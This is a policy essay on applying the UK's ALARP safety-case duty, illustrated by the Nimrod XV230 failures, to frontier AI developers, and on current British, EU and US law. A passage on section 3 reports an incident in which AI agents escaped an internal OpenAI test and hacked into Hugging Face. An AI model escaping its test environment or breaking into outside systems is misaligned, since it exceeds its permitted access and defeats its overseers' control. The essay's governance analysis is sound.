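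BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot pipe, was both open and unclassified. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not tell its customer how much was unfinished. The project team later dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "tolerable", which it plainly was not. QinetiQ approved BAE's work without reading any of the company's reports. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the sign-off happened during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

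The people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years. They treated the safety case as a record of what they already knew, so they had little reason to ask what else they could do about a fire. The Military Aviation Authority concludes that the case had not reduced the risks to ALARP.

A safety case can hide a further measure by wrongly listing it as already in place. The Nimrod case stated that a fire detection and suppression system protected the area around the pipe, but the area had neither. As a result, nobody had to justify leaving the system out or find out what it would cost. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it claimed that a classifier protected its product when the classifier ran on the website but not on the service it sells to programmers.

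People who worked on the aircraft could have corrected other errors, but few people at the fleet's base, RAF Kinloss, knew that the safety case existed. The case stated that the hot pipe was in use only while the engines started, but crews used it throughout flights. It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, but by 2006 the aircraft on operations were having about one a fortnight. If both figures described the whole fleet, that many leaks would have required about 3,000 aircraft in the air day and night.

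Perhaps nothing on XV230 broke. Haddon-Cave thought the fuel most likely came from an overflow during air-to-air refuelling, through a valve that was working as designed. A search limited to faulty parts would have missed this. Language models pose a similar problem, because a model that gives a clear, accurate answer to the wrong person has not malfunctioned.

The comparison is imperfect because the Nimrod team had decades of maintenance records and AI developers have nothing like them for catastrophic misuse. That difference makes "safe anyway" a worse argument for a model than it was for the aircraft. A fatal flaw in the Nimrod went unnoticed through thirty years of flying, and a frontier model may be in use for only a year or two.

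### Confirmation bias

Haddon-Cave thought that military safety cases in general had become "self-fulfilling prophesies", written to show that equipment was safe instead of to examine what might make it unsafe. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made a broader version of this criticism in 2011. People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe (confirmation bias), so an engineer whose task is to argue that a system is safe will look for signs of safety and can usually find some. Leveson thought that engineers should look for ways the system could be unsafe.

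Habli and colleagues, who defend safety cases, concede that a safety case can degenerate into bureaucracy if people adopt the method without the mindset behind it. They regard that mindset, a continual and open engagement with safety, as the method's greatest strength. This is a weak defence on its own, because a defender could blame any failure on the wrong mindset.

Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" but wanted the services to write them in-house, keep them short, and give the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major role. He also agreed with Kelly and John McDermid, another York engineer, that a case should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe", so he proposed the name "risk case". According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the ministry reviewed risk cases and rejected them.

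Clymer and colleagues use the term "risk case" differently. In 2024 they suggested that reviewers should read the developer's safety case alongside a risk case, which argues that the AI system is dangerous. Feakins and his co-authors object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Their objection is fair as history, but it doesn't justify leaving out an opposing argument, which is the most direct answer to Leveson.

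The further-measures claim gives some protection against confirmation bias, because completing it requires listing measures the developer has not taken. The bias can still affect the estimates, since a team that expects to reject a safeguard will easily find reasons to think it would be expensive and ineffective. For each important rejection, the developer could ask someone outside the product team to write the best argument for adopting the measure. The person deciding and the reviewer would both read that argument alongside the team's.

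### Who signs and who reviews

The Nimrod project team had a relatively junior person manage its safety case without adequate supervision. Someone that junior cannot insist on an expensive change. The person who signs a frontier developer's case should be able to delay the release and pay for further measures, which in most companies requires a senior executive. Specialists should sign for the evidence they produced, but the head of a safety team should not sign for a launch date that someone else controls.

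The safety case for a military aircraft has one owner at a time. The official responsible for buying the aircraft owns the safety case during development, and the person accountable for flying the aircraft takes over before it enters service. The Military Aviation Authority wants the handover early enough for the new owner to order more tests. An AI company could similarly transfer ownership from the head of training to the head of deployment several weeks before release.

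Independent reviewers need to see more than the finished document. An inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash heard from a former railway inspector that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground. To review a frontier model, they would need:

- the complete register, with its earlier versions and any objections from staff
- test results in full, including failures and abandoned tests
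- the product as customers will use it, and a version with the safeguards switched off
- private conversations with the staff who investigate misuse and the people who tried to break the safeguards
- the calculations behind each cost, including estimates of lost sales

Outside testers such as SecureBio already get some of this access, but a company will probably guard its sales forecasts more closely than its model's answers about viruses. Without the forecasts, a reviewer can't check a developer's decision to reject a risk-reduction measure mainly because it would lose customers. A confidentiality agreement could cover the forecasts, if it leaves the reviewer free to publish a conclusion the developer dislikes.

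The reviewer's role should also be written down. QinetiQ never clarified its role as independent adviser. A reviewer's signature should come with a list of the documents they read, the tests they repeated and the claims they did not examine.

### What the developer can publish

A list of rejected measures is more sensitive than a list of adopted ones, because attackers can learn from it which protections are missing. If a developer wrote that it had decided against reviewing conversations in a particular language, someone would switch to that language. The developer should keep such details from the public, along with the settings of its classifiers, any working jailbreaks, and dangerous biological information in the test results.

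A developer can still publish most of the argument, including the hazard, the limit, the kinds of measure it considered and its general reasons for rejecting them. For example, it could say that it considered longer testing before release and rejected it because the cost was more than 100 times the benefit. That would tell an attacker almost nothing useful, and the ratio would reveal much less about the company's finances than the underlying amounts would.

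If the developer has to withhold an entry, it can still disclose that the entry exists and whether the independent reviewer saw it. It can also publish the number of hazards still open, which would have been alarming in the Nimrod's case. To show that nobody rewrites the register later, the developer could publish a cryptographic hash of each version, which is a short code calculated from the file. The code does not reveal the register's contents, but altered text would produce a different code, so a reviewer can check years later that a file is the original.

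### When to reopen the decision

| Trigger | What it could look like | What to reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| A new capability result | The model passes a test that the case assumes it would fail, perhaps after cheap retraining | The limit, and the benefit of every rejected measure |
| A broken safeguard | Someone finds a universal jailbreak, or staff discover that a classifier was switched off | Good practice, and any rejected measure that would have provided a backup |
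| A cheaper measure | The cost falls below the figure stated in the measure's branch | That measure |
| A peer adopts a measure | A company with a similar product starts using it | That measure, or the search itself if the measure was never listed |
| Wider access | The developer adds free accounts, gives the model new tools or publishes its weights | The whole tree |

Wider access deserves the most thorough review because it can make an old decision unsafe even if the model has not changed. The Nimrod's makers fitted the hot pipe in about 1969 and permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. The refuelling equipment added a new way for fuel to escape in an aircraft that already had a pipe hot enough to ignite it. A developer that connects an existing model to laboratory equipment could create a similar hazard by combining two things that were acceptable separately.

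Each trigger needs a deadline and a person with the authority to act. In November 2004, while the safety case was still being prepared, a related hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture should have been a "wake up call".

Reopening a decision doesn't always mean withdrawing the product. After the loss of XV230, a coroner recommended grounding the Nimrod fleet until certain repairs were complete, but Haddon-Cave thought the coroner had misunderstood ALARP. Suspending a model while its developer repairs a safeguard is another measure to weigh, and a limited suspension, such as blocking questions about virology for a week, may remove most of the risk with much less sacrifice.

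### Reverse ALARP

A company can also misuse a review to remove protection it already has. Suppose a safety system on an old oil platform stops working, and the operator calculates that the cost of restoring it would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit because the platform has so few years of production left. Offshore engineers call this argument "reverse ALARP", and Oil & Gas UK, the industry's trade association, rejects it. The operator must still meet good practice, and because it had installed the system, good practice is to repair or reinstall it. The operator may leave the system out if the original reason for it no longer applies, for example because the operator has eliminated the hazard.

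Without using the term, HSE took a similar position in its note for major-hazard inspectors. It expected companies to relax controls only in exceptional circumstances, such as new evidence that a substance was far less toxic than thought, or a significant fall in the number of people at risk. It also told inspectors that the law rules out accepting a less protective option because it is significantly cheaper. HSE has since withdrawn the note, but its rule against using cost-benefit analysis to undermine good practice still applies.

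Oil & Gas UK's reasoning is somewhat hasty. A company may install something stricter than good practice. If every experimental safeguard became permanent, developers would have a reason not to experiment.

A better reason for the rule is that keeping a measure is usually cheap once a company has paid to install it. The classifiers in the earlier example cost £35 million for a model with one year of use, but only £5 million of that is for running them. If they prevent £10 million of harm, the ratio of cost to benefit is 3.5 before the developer builds them, so it could refuse them at a factor of 3. Once they exist, the ratio is 0.5 and the developer has to keep them. Another is that the rule stops a company from neglecting a safeguard until it fails and then citing the cost of repair to justify doing without it.

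Frontier models have short lives, so their developers will often be tempted by this argument. If a new jailbreak defeats a classifier two months before a model's retirement, the developer may decide that a repair isn't worth the money. Under the offshore rule, it would have to repair the classifier or provide equivalent protection. It is not reverse ALARP to replace a classifier with a cheaper one that works equally well, or to adjust one so that it refuses fewer biologists, as long as tests show that the adjusted classifier still blocks the dangerous requests.

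### Questions for a reviewer

1. How many hazards and options are still open or unclassified, and which of them could kill the most people? Hazard H73 was both open and unclassified when BAE Systems handed over its work.
2. Has someone tested every listed safeguard in the product that customers use? The Nimrod case relied on a fire suppression system that did not exist.
3. Do the people who deal with misuse every day recognise the system the case describes? The crews would have known that the hot pipe was in use throughout the flight.
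4. Do the estimated probabilities fit the incident record? The estimate for fuel leaks did not.
5. What did each person who signed actually read? QinetiQ approved reports that it had not read.
6. Who argued for the rejected measures, and what evidence would have changed the decision? On the Nimrod, people began with the belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway".
7. Which triggers have occurred since the last version, and what did the developer change? The ruptured duct in 2004 was a warning that came in time.
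8. Has the developer removed a safeguard, weakened one or left one unrepaired, and did it justify this by cost? If so, it may be making a reverse ALARP argument.

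## Whether the law requires this of AI developers

None of the main laws on frontier AI requires a developer to show that it has taken every reasonably practicable measure to reduce risk. Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 contains such a duty, and HSE says the Act applies "regardless of the technology being used". It is less certain whether the Act covers a frontier developer whose model endangers the public.

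### Could section 3 already apply?

Section 3 requires an employer to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its "undertaking" does not expose people it does not employ to risks to their health or safety. The undertaking need not be industrial. In 2007 a jury convicted the Metropolitan Police under section 3 over the operation in which officers shot Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent man, on the London Underground. A company that runs a model on its own servers to answer questions from millions of people is also conducting an undertaking. Since the courts read "risk" as the possibility of danger, a prosecutor would not have to wait until someone was harmed.

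The Act covers only Great Britain, however, so the prosecutor would have trouble reaching foreign developers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that American and Chinese firms, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, is the obvious exception. An American company's London office is also an employer, but it may have little liability if staff in San Francisco choose the safeguards.

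It is also debatable who creates the risk when a criminal misuses a model. HSE describes the duty holder as the person or organisation that creates the risk, and the criminal and the developer both contribute to it. The case against the developer is stronger if it hosts the model, because the harmful answer comes from the developer's own servers and the developer could have blocked it. If the developer published the weights, it could argue that its undertaking ended with the download and that someone else's computer produced the answer. Nobody appears to have tested either argument in court.

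Section 3 is also limited to health and safety. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes how AI agents escaped from an internal OpenAI test in summer 2026 and hacked into Hugging Face, a machine learning company. No customer was involved, so it would be hard to blame anyone but the developer. But a break-in at a software company does not by itself put anyone's health at risk. Section 3 would have been much more relevant if the agents had disrupted a hospital's computers.

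HSE's account of its role in AI concentrates on workplaces and on machinery and other products for use at work. HSE expects employers to assess any use of AI that affects workplace safety and to reduce the risk, including from cyberattacks, so far as is reasonably practicable. A warehouse that lets an AI system direct its forklift trucks clearly has to do this. HSE also claims a role wherever AI affects its work to "protect people and places", which is broad enough to include a frontier developer. But the projects it lists concern areas such as construction, pesticide sprayers and chemical plants. It plans to publish new guidance in 2026/27 on how health and safety law applies to AI.

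Section 6 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* may apply to developers more directly. It puts duties on anyone who designs, makes, imports or supplies an article for use at work. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*, these duties apply to AI and machine learning software, and suppliers must devise tests sufficient to show that their product is safe. The Act also requires designers to do any research necessary to discover risks and, so far as is reasonably practicable, to eliminate or minimise them. This requirement is very close to the further-measures claim, and it applies at the design stage, which is when safety engineers want it to apply.

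Section 6 covers importers, so it could apply to a foreign model through the British company that brings it in, though it isn't obvious that anyone "imports" a service that runs on servers in Virginia. The larger limitation is that section 6 protects people only when someone at work uses the article. It could cover a model that gives a chemical engineer dangerously wrong advice, but it fits badly with the catastrophic misuse that most safety case sketches are about, such as a terrorist asking for help at home.

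### A duty to prevent harm

The Commons committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The first of the ten gaps it identified is the lack of a definition of acceptable risk. The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept and which safeguards it requires. Each company now chooses its own threshold, so a developer can validly claim to meet a threshold that no public body has endorsed.

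Another gap is the lack of safety evidence before release. AISI depends on voluntary cooperation, and the committee warns that this does not guarantee access to new models before release or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The committee also found that nobody independently verifies safety claims and that no authority has the power to restrict or halt a deployment.

The committee's remedies include "a statutory duty requiring AI developers to prevent harm". It also lists targeted legislation, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention, and thinks all five may be necessary.

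The strictness of such a duty would depend on how Parliament qualified "prevent harm". Without any qualification, a developer would break the law whenever its model contributed to an injury, however careful the developer had been. A general-purpose model with hundreds of millions of users would probably contribute to one within days. Even the Coal Mines Act 1911, with its absolute duty to secure the roof, gave mine owners a defence of reasonable practicability. Parliament could use that test again, or it could require only reasonable care or risks below a limit set by a regulator.

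A legal duty to reduce risk would also not, by itself, make developers produce evidence that they had done so. The general duties in the 1974 Act require employers to take reasonably practicable measures, but not to submit a safety case. Separate regulations require safety cases for offshore platforms and major chemical sites. To fill the gap in evidence before release, Parliament would have to require AI developers to submit a demonstration that they had reduced risk as far as reasonably practicable to someone with the authority to reject it.

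The 1974 Act already contains a model for a power to halt deployments. Under section 22, an inspector who believes that an activity involves a risk of serious personal injury can, without first winning a prosecution, serve a prohibition notice that stops the activity until the employer fixes the problem.

### The government's position in December 2026

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Rough reports that the government had not introduced it by October 2026. Ministers had gained powers under the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, but had not used them. In September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told the Commons committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

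In the same month, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights pressed for more in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which called for an AI Bill and a new regulator. The committee objected that powerful developers can pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems, and it wanted responsibility to fall on whoever is best able to prevent harm. For most measures on a frontier model's options register, that is the developer, because a business such as a hospital that rents the model can't, for example, filter its training data.

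The government's reply on 20 November emphasised the role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Ten days later the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of senior MPs that common international principles should come before further national legislation. He hopes the G20 countries will agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit in November 2027, though he accepted that governments might have to act sooner. There is no timetable for a British AI Bill.

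The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for the compact: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors. None of them specifies how far a developer must reduce a risk. Experts need a standard to judge whether a developer manages its risks well, and that standard could be a threshold, good practice or ALARP. AISI may have to choose between these, because it is due to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

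The independent experts would also need access to the evidence. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, reminded the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence, according to a transcript Byrne published (*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). Burnham suggested that verifiers might work inside the laboratories. That would help particularly with rejected measures, because the reasons for rejecting them are often in internal emails and sales forecasts that a company would be reluctant to send outside.

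### The European and American standards

| Law or agreement | Operative words | What a developer owes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" | Mitigation, with no stated stopping point |
| EU Code of Practice | "ensure the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable" | A risk below criteria that the developer defines |
| California's SB 53 | "write, implement, comply with" and publish a "frontier AI framework" | Disclosure, and compliance with its own framework |
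| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it | No deployment that creates "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" | A risk that is not unreasonable |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Publish and follow a safety framework | Much the same as in California |
| White House Accord | Voluntary commitments to safety teams and outside auditors | An audit, against standards still to come |

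The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses the duty to "keep track of, document, and report" serious incidents without undue delay. Providers must also mitigate risks, but this duty is open-ended. A regulator could read it as requiring every sensible precaution, while a provider could equally argue that any reduction in a risk counts as mitigating it.

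The Code of Practice, which providers can use to show that they comply, resolves this in favour of a threshold. A company that signs it must define criteria for accepting each systemic risk, allow a safety margin, and go ahead only if the risks are acceptable. The company must justify its criteria, and the Commission can question them. But once the model meets the criteria with the safety margin, the Code's central test does not require the company to consider what another safeguard would cost.

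The EU wrote a stricter rule in Article 9 of the same Act, which covers "high-risk" systems such as software that sorts job applications. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development, and must also bring the remaining risk to a level judged acceptable. Article 9 contains both a further-measures claim and a threshold claim. Its wording is stricter than ALARP in one respect, because it mentions feasibility but not cost. Oddly, the Act's text requires more explicit risk reduction for a recruitment tool than for a model that might help someone make a weapon.

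In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent their models from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53, which became law in 2025, relies on disclosure instead. It requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, their thresholds for catastrophic capabilities and how they apply mitigations. Developers that don't follow their own framework face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

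SB 53 would therefore make a further-measures claim enforceable if a developer chose to make one. If a company's framework promised to adopt every safeguard whose cost was not grossly disproportionate to the risk reduction, California's attorney general could sue the company for leaving one out. But the law gives companies no reason to make that promise, and some reason to keep their frameworks vague.

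New York made a similar change. The first version of the RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law, and the amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The changes removed the prohibition, which was the most useful part of the bill for an ALARP argument because a small risk can still be unreasonable if the developer could easily have avoided it.

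At the federal level, there are only voluntary commitments. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. An auditor can check that a classifier is running and that someone reads its alerts. Whether auditors also ask about the safeguards a company rejected will depend on the standards.

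### How close reasonable care comes

American developers are still subject to negligence law, whatever these statutes leave out. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A frontier developer might therefore not escape liability by showing that its rivals had also left out a safeguard.

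The same judge, Learned Hand, later expressed the test as a formula. A defendant is negligent if B < PL, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. In ALARP terms, that is a disproportion factor of 1. Courts seldom calculate it, but it allows a rough comparison. Suppose a developer's risk is already below its threshold and the developer has promised no further safeguards. One available safeguard costs £1 million a year and prevents £4 million of expected harm, and another costs £15 million and prevents £10 million.

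| Legal standard | £1m to prevent £4m | £15m to prevent £10m |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | May refuse | May refuse |
| Disclosure | May refuse | May refuse |
| Reasonable care, by Hand's formula | Must adopt | May refuse |
| ALARP, with a factor of 3 | Must adopt | Must adopt |

Most of the gap between current AI laws and British safety law is in the first column. A statute requiring only reasonable care would be enough to oblige developers to look for cheap and effective measures, and American lawyers would find that standard more familiar than gross disproportion. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's proposal to replace gross disproportion with proportionality would move British law in the same direction and would also leave the first column unchanged.

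Negligence law has weaknesses that the 1974 Act avoids. It usually applies after someone has been harmed, and the injured person has to prove that the precaution was reasonable. A lawsuit is also little use after a catastrophe if the damage exceeds the company's assets. But the prospect of being sued may encourage developers to keep records. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues, from case studies of nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity, that transparency reduces the liability of responsible developers. If that is right, the fear that an options register would mostly help claimants is exaggerated, at least for companies with good reasons for rejecting precautions.

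### Should AI law import the duty?

The best argument for applying ALARP to AI developers is that the duty could take effect before anyone has agreed on a threshold for acceptable risk. Britain has not set one for frontier AI, and doing so may take years. Meanwhile, a regulator could ask a developer why it had not fixed a known weakness when the fix would take its engineers a week, and the developer could answer without a national consensus on the tolerable probability of a pandemic. Once a threshold was set, the duty would still apply to risks below it.

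A law that sets a goal such as "reasonably practicable" is also more flexible than one that names a technology or a quantity of computing, which can go out of date when developers find a cheaper way to train. Parliament passed the 1974 Act before the personal computer, and HSE can still apply it to an AI system in a warehouse.

Because the standard is flexible, a developer may not know what the law requires until an inspector or a court decides. The standard has also been criticised as too lenient. The European Commission thought the British phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" let employers off too lightly, and in case C-127/05 it took the United Kingdom to the European Court of Justice. It argued that EU law obliged employers to ensure their workers' safety, with only narrow exceptions for unforeseeable or exceptional events. On that view, an employer should not escape responsibility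 by proving that a precaution would have been grossly disproportionate to the risk.

The court dismissed the case in June 2007. It held that the EU directive did not make employers liable regardless of fault, and that the Commission had not shown that the British qualification fell short of the directive's requirements. The judgment concerned workers rather than the public, and it found the phrase compatible with the directive without deciding whether it was a good rule. Still, it shows that "reasonably practicable" is not too flexible for a serious safety regime to use.

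Eighteen years later the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce complained of the opposite, that companies overspend to avoid arguing with the regulator. The government responded by promising its statutory definition. A frontier developer under the same pressure might add so many checks that biologists stopped using its models, and unlike a nuclear operator's costs, much of that burden would fall on users. The test already lets a developer refuse checks that achieve almost nothing, but the developer would need a regulator willing to confirm in writing that it accepts the refusal.

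The most serious objection is therefore that the regulator may lack the competence to enforce the duty. ONR has specialist inspectors, a licensing system and decades of experience with reactors, yet companies still find its judgements hard to predict. Britain has no equivalent for frontier AI. AISI has the technical knowledge but no power to regulate, and HSE has the powers but is still building its expertise in AI. If Parliament gave the duty to a weak regulator, the likely failure would be the reverse of the one the Taskforce found. Developers would declare safeguards impracticable, citing costs that only they could see, and nobody would be able to contradict them.

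Parliament could reduce that danger by keeping the 1974 Act's rule that the accused must prove that nothing more was reasonably practicable, and its power for inspectors to stop dangerous work. It could reach foreign companies by applying the duty to anyone who offers a model to British customers, though this would do little about weights that people can download from abroad. The duty would probably work best at first for hosted models, where the developer controls the safeguards and can add more after release.

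Copying the nuclear proposal to treat broadly acceptable risks as ALARP would be a mistake for frontier AI, because any developer who said its risk was low enough could then make a threshold claim in place of the further-measures claim. A nuclear site can point to measured radiation doses as evidence of low risk, but a frontier developer would be relying on its own estimate for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.
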